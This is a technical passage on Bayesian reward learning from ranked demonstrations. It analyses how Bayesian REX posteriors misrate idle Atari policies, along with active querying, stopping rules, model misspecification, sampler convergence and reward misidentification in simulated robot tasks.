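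The changes to A and D are the most informative because the data included no rollouts of either policy. D's inferred reward per step was about twice A's before the correction and more than seven times A's afterwards. In actual game points, D earns about four times as much per step. The two added games seem to have shifted the posterior from rewarding elapsed time towards rewarding broken bricks, though it now overstates the difference between the policies.

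The MAP policy's new scores are higher than its own label would explain. If its old scores were roughly normal, with a mean of 98.2 and a lower bound of −370.2, their standard deviation was about 285. Discarding every reward function that gave the policy a lower score than the recorded games would then give a mean of around 270 and a lower bound of around 35, but the actual values are 606.8 and 289.1. The idle label may explain the rest of the increase, since a reward function that gives less reward for idling may give more for breaking bricks. Brown and colleagues added both games at once, so we can't separate their effects.

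Some of the change could also come from the sampler. Each random walk starts at a random point, and two walks on the same data can give different scores if they are too short. Brown and Niekum plotted three randomly chosen weights from their 2019 Breakout run and judged that the walk was mixing rapidly, but three of 65 weights in one run is a weak check. Running the sampler several times on the original 66 pairs would be a better check, because it would show how much the scores vary without any new rankings. The published tables give only one set of scores before the correction and one after.

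### Seaquest with one added clip

In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added only a clip of 3,000 steps from the idle policy's run of 99,994.

| Seaquest | Game score | Mean before | Mean after | 5% lower bound before | 5% lower bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 338.6 | 24.3 | 0.5 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| B | 827.2 | 53.6 | 3.7 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 872.2 | 56.0 | 3.8 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| D | 887.6 | 55.8 | 3.2 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
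| Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | −321.7 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

The idle policy falls from first place to last on both scores. Every other score falls too, and the means of the other four policies shrink by a factor of at least 14. Before the correction, all five policies earned between 0.022 and 0.025 per step, so most of that reward was probably for how long they played rather than how well. After the correction, B, C and D earn between 0.0014 and 0.0017 per step, and the idle policy loses 0.0032.

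The order of the policies is more of a concern than their smaller scores, because the posterior's scores have no natural unit. D is the best player by game score, but it now ranks below both B and C. It was already slightly below C before the correction, but it ranked correctly above B, which it beats by 60 points. The correction put that pair in the wrong order but helped overall, raising the coefficient for the five policies from 0 to 0.6.

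The means of C and D now differ by 0.6, while each policy's lower bound is 1.7 below its mean. These figures don't show how consistently C scores higher than D across the sampled reward functions, because the two policies' scores can rise and fall together. Computing w·(Φ(C) − Φ(D)) for every sampled vector w and counting how often it is positive would show this. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and would be a sensible check on every pair of policies after a correction.

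The length of the clip also matters. Ranking it last favors reward functions that give 3,000 idle steps a lower return than the worst recorded game, but idling could still earn a small positive reward. If the clip had a return of 1, the full run would have a return of about 33 at the same reward per step, ten times D's new mean. This problem didn't arise because the posterior gave idling a negative reward. A longer clip would guard against it, but the likelihood would then allow almost no chance that the label was wrong.

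This evidence comes from two games, each corrected once, and the policies whose ratings improved most are the ones that Brown and colleagues had just added to the data. The idle policy does the same thing every time, so scoring it again is close to testing on the training data. A harder test would be to rank an idle run and then score a policy that avoids the task in some other way, such as the Beam Rider ship that shuttled between two lines of fire. Brown and colleagues report no such test.

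### Negative scores and the prior on the worst game

The negative idle scores seem inconsistent with the prior that Brown and colleagues describe, which excludes any weights that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return. Once the idle run is in the data, it is the lowest-ranked demonstration, so its return should never be negative.

In Breakout, the idle policy's mean is −5.0, and its runs hardly differ from one another. In Seaquest, the mean of −321.7 is equivalent to about −10 for 3,000 steps. The ranked clip could still have a positive return if the early part of the run looked very different from the rest, but little changes on the screen while the agent idles. The simplest explanations are that the rule still applied to the worst of the original twelve games or that the experimenters had dropped it. The new scores for A are compatible with either, since they are close to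 zero in both games. The paper doesn't specify which version of the rule applied.

Whether a correction works can depend on this choice. Suppose we apply the rule to the idle run in the toy example. It excludes (1, −0.4), the only vector that agreed with the new label. Of the other three, (1, 0.3) is the most likely and receives 99.99% of the probability. The idle policy would then score 30 and the active one 13, so reweighting would still rank the idle policy first. A new random walk could still find survival weights between 0 and 1/9, which satisfy both the rule and the label. But the idle policy's score would then never be negative, so a user looking for a strongly negative lower bound as a warning sign would not see one.

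There is no reason for a deliberately useless run to have a positive return, so anyone who repeats the procedure should keep applying the rule to the original worst game or use a prior without the rule, as Brown and Niekum did in 2019.

### Choosing which behaviour to rank

Brown and colleagues call the two Breakout rollouts "active queries", but they chose the policies themselves. In *active learning* proper, an algorithm chooses the most useful question to ask next.

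Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the choice on policy loss. Their motivating example is a robot that watches someone put a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or next to a particular cup, and the robot should ask about the situation in which guessing wrong would cost the most. The algorithm, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

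1. Sample reward functions with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and compute the best policy for the most probable one.
2. For each state s and each sampled reward function R, compute how much return this policy loses by starting in s, compared with the best policy for R.
3. Take a high quantile of these losses for each state, such as the 95% quantile.
4. Ask the person what to do in the state where this quantile is highest, and add the answer to the data.
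5. Sample again, and stop when the highest quantile is below a chosen threshold.

An older method, Active Sampling, queries the state where the sampled reward functions disagree most about the right action. The 2018 paper compares it with ActiveVaR on a small grid with coloured squares. Both methods query the same corner first. Active Sampling then queries another state next to a blue square, while ActiveVaR queries one next to a yellow square. The agent can't avoid blue from any of the rightmost squares, so learning more about blue wouldn't lead to a better policy there.

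On random eight-by-eight grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than Active Sampling or random questions. In a simulated driving task, its questions moved from common situations to rarer ones as the number of initial demonstrations grew.

ActiveVaR can also have the person label the good and bad parts of a run that starts in the riskiest state. This is closer to ranking an Atari rollout, because the person only has to judge behaviour rather than demonstrate it. ARC, a competing method that picks the run expected to reveal most about the reward, learned more from each run. But it took 866 seconds to choose one, which is too slow for a robot with a person waiting next to it, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

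ActiveVaR doesn't carry over easily to Atari, because the loss requires the best policy for every sampled reward function. A cheaper criterion uses only the predicted answers. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose the pair of trajectories with the highest *information gain*:

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

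p is the probability that one sampled reward function assigns to a particular answer, and the averages are taken over the sample. H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer, from zero for a certain answer to 1 bit for a probability of 50%. The first term is high when the average probability is near 50%. Subtracting the second term gives a low value to pairs for which every reward function assigns a probability near 50%, because the answer would be mostly noise.

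In the toy example, the probability that the idle run is better is close to 1 under three of the four vectors and 0 under the fourth. The average probability of the correct answer, that the idle run is worse, is therefore 25%. The information gain is 0.81 bits, so this would be an excellent pair to ask about. If only one vector in 100 penalised idling, the gain would be 0.08 bits and the pair would be near the bottom of the list, even though the correct answer would eliminate 99% of the sample.

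Seaquest resembled this second case because about 95% of the sampled reward functions gave the idle policy a score of at least 842.5. Information gain favors questions on which the sampled reward functions disagree, so it can miss the most dangerous misratings, where nearly all of them agree on a wrong rating. ActiveVaR has a similar weakness, because a 95% quantile doesn't reflect losses that occur under fewer than 5% of the reward functions. Someone still has to think of policies that avoid the task, such as idling, moving at random or repeating one action, and score them regardless of what the algorithm selects.

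### Updating the posterior after every answer

Ten minutes of sampling is acceptable for one or two corrections, but sampling again after each of sixty answers would take ten hours. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, avoids resampling by adjusting the existing posterior after each answer. It uses an *extended Kalman filter*, a method from signal processing that represents what we know as a normal distribution and updates it with every new measurement.

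A normal distribution over all the weights of a neural network would be far too large to store, so PreferenceEKF works in a smaller space. It first trains the reward network on eight labelled pairs and records how the weights move during training. From these movements it derives 200 directions, and afterwards it only changes the weights along them. If z holds the 200 coordinates, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the update after an answer y (1 or 0) is

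μ ← μ + K(y − ŷ) and Σ ← Σ − KSKᵀ

where S = HΣHᵀ + V and K = ΣHᵀ/S

Here ŷ is the predicted probability of the answer, H shows how ŷ would change with each coordinate, and V allows for noise. The gain K determines how far the answer moves the mean. The computer processes each answer once and never has to return to it.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on twelve simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and navigating a maze. A program answered the questions using the true reward, with roughly 5% to 15% of its answers wrong. Each method was allowed 60 questions per run, and every run was repeated with twelve random seeds. With active questions, PreferenceEKF took 12.1 minutes. *Last-layer MCMC*, which like Bayesian REX runs a random walk over the final layer of the network, took 780.2 minutes because it had to sample again after each answer. The two predicted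 held-out preferences about equally well.

The experiments also show how much it helps to choose questions actively rather than at random. The table gives the improvement in predicting held-out preferences over the course of learning.

| Method | Improvement from active questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
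| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active questions were not significantly better than random ones for PreferenceEKF. They helped the ensemble most, but it still did worse than PreferenceEKF. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods led to similar performance, so the differences in prediction had little effect on behaviour in these tasks.

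A Kalman filter can do little to correct a misrated policy when the model is confident and wrong, because the correct answer barely changes the model. H contains the factor ŷ(1 − ŷ), which is largest when the prediction is 50% and almost zero when the model is confident. Zhou and Biyik present this as a benefit, since the model changes most where it is unsure.

This version of the toy example treats only the survival weight as uncertain, with the same mean (0.2) and variance (0.125) as in the four vectors. At the mean, the predicted probability that the active run is better is 0.03%. With Zhou and Biyik's noise setting of 0.07, one update lowers the mean weight only to about 0.15, so the idle policy (14.6) still wrongly scores above the active one (11.5). Exact Bayesian inference from the same starting distribution would give the idle policy a mean score of about −14. In practice, PreferenceEKF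 recalculates H five times for each answer, which can produce a larger correction. Its clips are also only 50 steps long, so extreme predictions are less likely than with a whole Atari game. Still, running the full sampler again is safer for a policy that the posterior confidently misrates.

The filter's settings also matter. Zhou and Biyik found that with a wide starting distribution and a small allowance for noise, predictions improved for a few questions and then got steadily worse. With the opposite settings, the model hardly learned at all. The filter also describes only one peak of the posterior, as a Laplace approximation does. This is a problem when the answers fit either a reward for survival or a reward for hitting targets, but not a mixture of the two.

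### When to stop asking

PreferenceEKF stops after 60 questions, whether or not the resulting policy is good enough. ActiveVaR stops when the worst state's loss is below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues apply their threshold to the normalised loss of the whole policy.

They compared their rule with two simpler ones. The *convergence* rule, which they also used in their user study, waits until the learned policy stops changing. The *validation* rule sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy chooses the same actions as the person in all of them. A good rule should stop when the true loss is below the threshold and not before, so Trinh and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score:

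F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP is the number of runs in which the robot stopped with a good enough policy, FP the number in which it stopped too early, and FN the number in which it kept asking although its policy was already good enough. A perfect rule scores 1.

On grids and in a driving simulator, the loss bound had an F1 score close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 and required at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed somewhat fewer demonstrations there but was much less accurate, since a policy can stay the same just because the last few demonstrations were alike. In two tasks with continuous states, landing a spacecraft and steering around lava, the loss bound needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative. Over all the tests, its F1 scores were significantly higher than the convergence rule's but not the validation rule's,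 so its main advantage over the validation rule is that it needs less data.

Trinh and colleagues then combined the stopping rule with ActiveVaR's way of choosing states. In the grid and driving tasks, the robot needed about 13% fewer states than with random selection, a modest reduction, with no loss of accuracy. The people in their user study, who chose their own demonstrations, needed over 60% fewer than the simulated demonstrator that picked states at random. People seem to be good at choosing informative examples, although the comparison wasn't controlled.

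The stopping rule also tolerated some bad demonstrations. Its accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of them were suboptimal, but the rate of stopping too early passed 5% when about 20% were. Stopping too early is the more serious error, since the robot then uses a policy that isn't good enough.

For Atari, the normalised loss has the same problem as ActiveVaR. Trinh and colleagues also propose a rule that compares the robot's policy with a known baseline and needs no best policy:

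improvement = (V(robot) − V(baseline)) / V(baseline)

The robot stops when the 5% lower bound on the improvement exceeds a target such as 20%. In tests, the F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1. However, the formula divides by the baseline's value, so the improvement has the wrong sign when that value is negative. In the corrected toy example, the active policy scores 6 and the idle baseline scores −40, so the improvement is 46 / −40, or −115%, which makes the better policy look much worse. Using the difference w·(Φ(robot) − Φ(baseline)) avoids this, but the user then has to set the target in the posterior's reward units.

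All of these rules rely on the posterior they are meant to check. In Seaquest, before the correction, the idle policy's lower bound was about 15 times D's mean score, so a rule that compared the two would almost certainly have accepted idling as an improvement on D and ended the queries to the user. A user can reduce this risk by also requiring that policies known to be useless score below the one under consideration, a condition the original Seaquest posterior would have failed.

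## Errors that added rankings cannot remove

Ranking a misrated run and sampling again corrected the idle policy's score in both games where Brown and colleagues tried it. For the same procedure to work on another policy, five things have to be true:

1. The features differ between the misrated behaviour and the behaviours that the person compares it with.
2. The person ranks the new run correctly.
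3. The Bradley-Terry formula describes how people make mistakes.
4. Comparisons between runs can settle the part of the reward that matters.
5. The random walk reaches the reward functions that fit the enlarged data.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on good features, accurate rankings and a rapidly mixing walk. If any of these conditions fails, adding more rankings doesn't fix the problem, and in some cases makes it worse.

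### Behaviours with the same feature counts

Suppose a person ranks run j above run i, and the two runs have equal feature counts, so that Φ(j) − Φ(i) is zero. For every weight vector w,

P(j preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·0)) = 1/2

Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of every weight vector by 1/2, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The posterior therefore stays the same, even if the label is repeated a thousand times or β is raised.

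If a useless new run has the same feature counts as a good one, the two runs have the same score under every w, so their means and lower bounds always tie. The person also ranks the new run against the other recorded games, and those rankings can change the posterior. But any change that lowers the new run's score lowers the good run's score by the same amount.

A label comparing two runs with nearly equal feature counts provides little more information than one comparing runs with equal counts. If the difference in feature counts has length |d|, one label can change the relative odds of two weight vectors by a factor of at most exp(β|d|). With β = 1 and |d| = 0.1, that is about 11%. A user can easily detect this problem for a given pair of runs by calculating |d| before asking the person for a label.

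It is harder to judge whether this happens on Atari. Brown and colleagues found that their network's reconstruction of Space Invaders from its features follows the enemy ships but seems to leave out the player's ship. They think the features probably contain the ship's position anyway. If the features didn't, hiding behind a shelter and standing in the open would look the same until the ship got hit.

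### True rankings that cancel out

A missing feature can also cause errors when the recorded features differ. Suppose a person correctly ranks a long, skilful game above a short, clumsy one, and the short, clumsy game above a long, idle one. If elapsed time is the only recorded feature that differs between these games, the first ranking implies a positive weight on time and the second implies a negative one.

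Let d be the difference in feature counts for the first label and −d for the second, and write x for βw·d. The probability of both labels is

1 / ((1 + exp(−x)) (1 + exp(x))) = 1 / (2 + exp(x) + exp(−x))

The probability of both labels is highest at x = 0, at 25%, and falls to 10% at x = 2 and 0.7% at x = 5. Together, the two labels favour weights that give elapsed time no value, and every further pair of such labels narrows the posterior around those weights. Under them, all three games get the same score.

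If one kind of label is more common, the fitted reward for elapsed time depends on the mix of labels, and therefore on which questions the experimenter happened to ask. When three quarters of the labels favour the longer game, the best fit is x = ln 3, or about 1.1.

Seaquest may be a mild case of this. The correction there shrank the scores of every policy that plays and ranked the best player below two weaker ones. Having too few features that distinguish skilful play from waiting would produce that pattern, but other causes are possible.

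### What the pre-training contributed

Brown and colleagues tested how much the features matter by training them on the rankings alone, the four self-supervised tasks alone, or both. They then ran the sampler and trained two policies per game, one on the average reward function and one on the most probable. The table gives the two policies' game scores, lower score first.

| Game | Best demonstration | Rankings only | Self-supervised only | Both |
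|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 and 4,276 | 144 and 180 | 5,505 and 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390 and 410 | 360 and 367 | 391 and 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 and 479 | 0 and 0 | 135 and 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 671 and 675 | 674 and 683 | 606 and 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,395 and 1,482 | 391 and 396 | 961 and 1,119 |

The column for self-supervised features matters most here. The sampler received the same 66 correct labels in all three conditions, so only the features differed. In Beam Rider and Enduro, poor features led to policies far worse than the best demonstration, even though the labels were correct.

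Adding the self-supervised tasks to the rankings helped less consistently. If we compare the better policy in each cell, the combination won in three of five games, but in Space Invaders the rankings alone did better by about a third. The choice of features hardly mattered in Breakout and Seaquest. The experiment is also only indirect evidence of how accurately the posterior scores other policies, because it measured how well policies trained on the rewards played.

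### Retraining the features

Retraining the network with the new run included is a good remedy because the network can then learn whatever feature was missing. It is the only remedy when the feature counts are equal, but it gives up much of the computation saved by adding a ranking without retraining.

When a new network replaces the old one, the old weight vectors become meaningless, because each weight multiplied a feature that no longer exists. Every recorded frame has to go through the new network, including the frames used to score policies. For 100 idle Seaquest games of 99,994 steps each, that is about 10 million frames. Every policy then needs a new score, which may be wrong even for a policy that the old posterior rated correctly.

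One new game also gives the network very little to learn from. A network with thousands of weights can separate an idle Breakout run from the rest by the absence of a ball on the screen, but that would not help it detect a policy that releases the ball and then avoids the task in some other way. Brown and colleagues suggest pre-training on exploratory play, which needs no rankings and would show the network more of the game. They leave open how to tell when a relevant feature is missing.

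Retraining also can't help if the person's preference depends on the order of events. The return adds up rewards for single states, each covering four frames, so two runs that visit the same states in a different order have equal feature counts, whatever features are used. To capture such a preference, the state would have to include some memory of earlier events.

### The cost of one mistaken label

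The Atari experiments included no mistaken labels. When runs are long, the Bradley-Terry formula gives such labels a very low probability under the true reward. For example, if two runs differ in return by 20 under the true reward and β = 1, a correct label has a probability of almost 1 and a wrong one has a probability of about two in a billion.

Correct labels on such pairs therefore add almost no evidence for the true reward, and a single mistake is strong evidence against it. One mistake lowers the true reward's likelihood as much as being indifferent on almost 29 correctly labelled pairs would. Given equal priors, a false reward function that agrees with the mistaken label, is indifferent on 20 other pairs and fits the rest would end up about 460 times as probable as the true one.

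A simple defence is to build a fixed rate of mistakes into the likelihood:

P(label) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−x))

where x is now β times the difference in return in favour of the labelled run. No label can then have a probability below 5%, so one mistake costs the true reward no more than about four coin flips. The price is a more difficult posterior. The logarithm of the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood is a concave function of the weights, which means it has no separate peaks. With the fixed error rate added, it can have several, and a random walk can get stuck on one of them.

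### Growing confidence in the wrong reward

Occasional mistakes do less harm than a systematic mismatch between the formula and the person. Suppose a person cares only about bricks and mislabels 10% of pairs, no matter how large the gap between the two games is. In half of the pairs, the player breaks one more brick in the better game, and both games last equally long. In the other half, the player breaks ten more bricks in the better game, which also lasts 1,000 steps longer.

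Let a be the reward per brick and b the reward per 100 steps, with β = 1 and no limit on the size of the weights. The formula gives a 10% error rate only when the difference in return is ln 9, or about 2.2. To match the labels, the weights must satisfy

a = 2.2 and 10a + 10b = 2.2

so b is about −1.98. The person doesn't care how long a game lasts, but the inferred reward strongly penalises every step. Under these weights, a game with two bricks in 100 steps scores 2.4, and a game with ten bricks in 1,000 steps scores only 2.2.

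More labels make the posterior narrower without making it more accurate. With a weak prior, increasing the number of labels of each kind from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of b from about 0.33 to about 0.03, but the posterior is still centred on −1.98.

These weights exactly reproduce the error rates in both kinds of pairs, so testing them on more pairs of the same kinds would not show that they are wrong. Testing them on two games with the same number of broken bricks, one lasting 1,000 steps longer, would show it. The formula predicts that the person will almost always prefer the shorter game, but they would actually choose at random.

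With three or more kinds of pairs, the weights usually can't match every error rate. The posterior then narrows around the weights whose predictions are closest to the person's actual choices. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which for a label with true probability p and predicted probability q is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

averaged over the pairs. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove under fairly general conditions that a posterior based on a wrong model approaches a normal distribution that shrinks around this closest answer. They also show that its width can be wrong. In their example, the model assumes measurements with a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, a 95% credible interval for the mean contains it only 67% of the time, and at 10 only 16%, however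 many measurements there are.

In that example, the interval at least has the right centre. With rewards, the closest-fitting reward function can itself be wrong, as it was about the value placed on survival. Berk (1966) found in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when several candidates fit equally closely, the posterior may not converge to any one of them.

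*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) extends the normal approximation to any model with a concave log-likelihood and a log-concave prior, without the usual smoothness conditions. Bradley-Terry labels with linear rewards give a concave log-likelihood, but Bayesian REX doesn't have a log-concave prior because it fixes the length of the weight vector at one.

If labels are less reliable than β implies, a model with free weights can shrink them all by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Bayesian REX can't do this because its weights must have length one. Suppose the better game in every pair breaks ten more bricks, a second feature is equal in both games, and the person again errs 10% of the time. The brick weight that fits these labels is 0.22, so the second weight has to be about 0.98 or −0.98, even though the labels contain no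 information about the second feature.

### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

No formula for human judgement will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the formula causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Most of the research on this question concerns demonstrations, not rankings.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one unfavourable and one favourable result. The unfavourable result is that in any task with continuous actions, for any data set, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator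 contrived.

The good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that every observation penalises moving the reward parameters in any direction, at a rate of at least c. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

For example, if c = 0.1 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.2, and halving the divergence halves this bound.

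Hong and colleagues then tested this relationship on small grids and in a spacecraft landing game. Their simulated demonstrators underestimated randomness, overvalued immediate reward or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. In every test, the reward error shrank as the model matched the demonstrator more closely.

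This is encouraging, but each of these tasks had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad. Bayesian REX has 64 parameters, and one comparison constrains them in only one direction, so c is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

Skalse and Abate (2022) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ask when a learner with unlimited demonstrations is guaranteed to recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators are exponentially more likely to take better actions. If that model is wrong, the guarantee holds only when the error is limited to the value of the confidence parameter. If the learner only has to identify the best policies, the guarantee holds for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

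Ranking all policies exactly is a strict standard, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the size of the error. Its distance between two rewards is 0 when both rank all policies the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite. If the learner assumes a wrong discount factor or wrong probabilities of moving between states, however small the mistake, it has no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5.

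Skalse and Abate also criticise the squared error that Hong and colleagues use. A reward function with tiny values and its negative are very close by that measure, but they rank policies in opposite orders. However, Skalse and Abate's own results concern the worst case over all possible rewards. They acknowledge that limiting the rewards to a suitable set might rule out the bad cases, and that a more probabilistic definition of robustness might give more favourable results.

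*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compared a learner that knew how its demonstrator was irrational with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

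Rankings avoid some of these problems, because the likelihood doesn't depend on a discount factor or on how the person plans. But the likelihood assumes that the person weights rewards equally throughout the run. Suppose they instead discount by 1% per step. One brick at step 10 is worth 0.90 to them and two bricks at step 200 are worth 0.27 together, so they prefer the game with one brick. The sampler treats that ranking as evidence that bricks are bad.

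On this evidence, small errors in the model of the person are probably harmless in many simple tasks, but nobody has shown that they are harmless for a posterior over 64 learned features. Testing the posterior's predictions on new kinds of pairs is a better safeguard than either set of theorems.

### What comparisons leave open

Some uncertainty remains even with the right features, a correct model of the person and unlimited labels. Comparisons between whole games can't detect bonuses that cancel out over a game. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between fragments of any length, down to a single step, can detect them.

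Rewards for events that can't happen matter only when the environment changes. If a simulated robot can't fall over but the real one can, comparing simulated runs can't constrain the reward for falling. The score of any policy that makes the real robot fall therefore depends on the prior.

Labels without mistakes, like those for the Atari games, also do not show how large the differences in return are. The posterior still contains definite sizes for these differences, but they come partly from the chosen β and the fixed length of the weight vector.

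Asking people to choose between options with uncertain outcomes would help. For example, a person could say whether they prefer a player who always produces a middling game or one who is equally likely to produce the best game or the worst. Skalse and colleagues show that a full set of such preferences determines the reward well enough to rank every policy in that environment.

The small number of games was a more basic limit on the Atari experiments. Twelve games give 66 pairwise differences in feature counts, but these are all combinations of the eleven differences between the worst game and each of the others. The labels therefore constrain the weights in at most 11 of 64 directions, and the prior on the worst game's return adds at most one more.

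There are at least 52 other directions. For every weight vector, the posterior gives equal probability to the vector with its components in those directions reversed. These components cancel in the average, so a policy's mean score does not depend on what the policy does in those directions. The lower bound does, because the scores spread out. This may partly explain why the excellent Breakout MAP policy had such a low bound.

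Each added run lets the labels cover at most one new direction, so covering all 64 would take at least 53 more runs. Fewer may be enough in practice if many of the learned features rise and fall together.

### When the walk misses part of the posterior

The example with two possible values for the second weight, 0.98 and −0.98, also shows how sampling can fail. Suppose there are 20 labels, two of them wrong, and a policy has feature counts of (10, 10). The policy scores about 12 under the weights with 0.98 and −7.6 under those with −0.98. The two groups of weights are equally probable, so the mean should be 2.2 and the lower bound should be below −7.

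A walk that changes the weights a little at a time has to pass through (1, 0) to get from one group to the other. The posterior there is about 700,000 times lower than at either peak, so the walk will almost certainly stay in the group where it started. If it started in the first group, both the mean and the lower bound will be close to 12. More labels of the same kind make the crossing harder. With 40 labels and four mistakes, the posterior at (1, 0) is about 500 billion times lower than at either peak.

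With 64 weights, a walk can often go around such a barrier, so this doesn't prove that the Atari walks got stuck. But they were slow. Brown and colleagues used noise of 0.005 per weight in four of the five games. If there were no labels or prior restrictions, the sampler would accept every step, and the correlation between the current and starting weights would fall by about 63 × 0.005² / 2, or 0.08%, per step. At that rate, the 195,000 steps after the burn-in are equivalent to about 77 independent samples, and the worst 5% would contain about four of them.

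The real figure could be higher or lower, because labels shrink the region the walk has to cover but also make it reject steps. Keeping 9,750 weight vectors doesn't resolve this uncertainty, and the paper reports no test of convergence.

A walk stuck in one group looks stable, so the user needs several walks from scattered starting points. If two groups are equally easy to reach, two walks end up in the same group half the time, but eight walks all do so less than 1% of the time. To compute R-hat, a standard statistic, the user divides the variance of all the samples together by the average variance within each walk and takes the square root. The result should be close to 1, but it is about 13 for two walks stuck in different groups in the example above.

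Before asking for a new ranking, the user can test a misrated policy more directly by starting a walk from weights that give the policy a low score, using only the original labels. If the walk finds weights there that are about as probable as those in the first sample, the first walk probably missed a plausible group, and the user needs better sampling. If the walk soon moves to the region the first sample covered, the original data favoured the wrong rating, and a new ranking is the right thing to try.

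## Training new policies against the posterior

In the Breakout and Seaquest corrections, the experimenters rescored existing policies. But people usually infer a reward to train a new policy on it, and a posterior corrected for one policy can still give the next one an inaccurate score.

This can happen in the toy shooting game. Ranking the active run above the idle one stopped the posterior from overrating idleness, but it left nearly all the probability on weights of 1 per target and −0.4 per 100 steps. Under these weights, a reckless policy that hits 8 targets and dies after 200 steps would score 7.2, while the active policy, with 10 targets in 1,000 steps, scores 6. Training would therefore favour the reckless policy. If the human's true weights are 1 and 0.05, which also agree with the ranking, the active policy is better, scoring 10.5 against 8.1.

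### Why training is harder than scoring

Suppose we score 1,000 policies, and each score is the policy's true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a policy picked at random, the error is zero on average. The highest-scoring policy has a score of about 4.6 on average, and half of that is error, because selecting for a high score also selects for a large error.

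The problem is worse when the scores are less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. If the errors for half of the policies have a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring policy almost always comes from that half. It scores about 9.6, but its true value is about 1. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 1,000 policies, so it tends to find behaviour that the data don't cover and whose inferred reward is too high.

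An exact posterior would account for this. If we knew the sizes of the errors, we would halve the scores of the familiar policies and divide the others by ten. The highest-scoring policy would then be a familiar one with a predicted value of about 2.1, and on average this prediction would be right. In theory, a Bayesian can therefore train on the posterior mean without being disappointed on average, but only if the prior, features and model of the labels are right. Bayesian REX assumes that they are.

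### Accurate on the test set, wrong in use

The clearest early evidence came from three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In Reacher, an arm touches a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. For each task, Tien, He and colleagues trained reward networks on 52,326 pairs of runs, ranked by the true reward. The runs came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in.

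The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Learned-reward score: trained on learned / on true | Success rate: trained on learned / on true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards ranked almost all test pairs correctly, but two of the three policies trained on them nearly always failed. Weak training can't explain the failures, because the failing policies scored higher under the learned reward than the policies that did the task properly.

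The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. Most runs in the data approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth usually meant a better run. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the data, and spinning produced speeds far outside the range the network was trained on.

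Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- *Irrelevant features.* Removing inputs such as joint speeds, which don't affect the true reward, greatly improved the Reacher policy. It didn't help in feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which does matter.
- *Noisy labels.* Noise made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.
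- *Missing information.* In another feeding experiment, hiding the food from the reward network cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward network needed this information.

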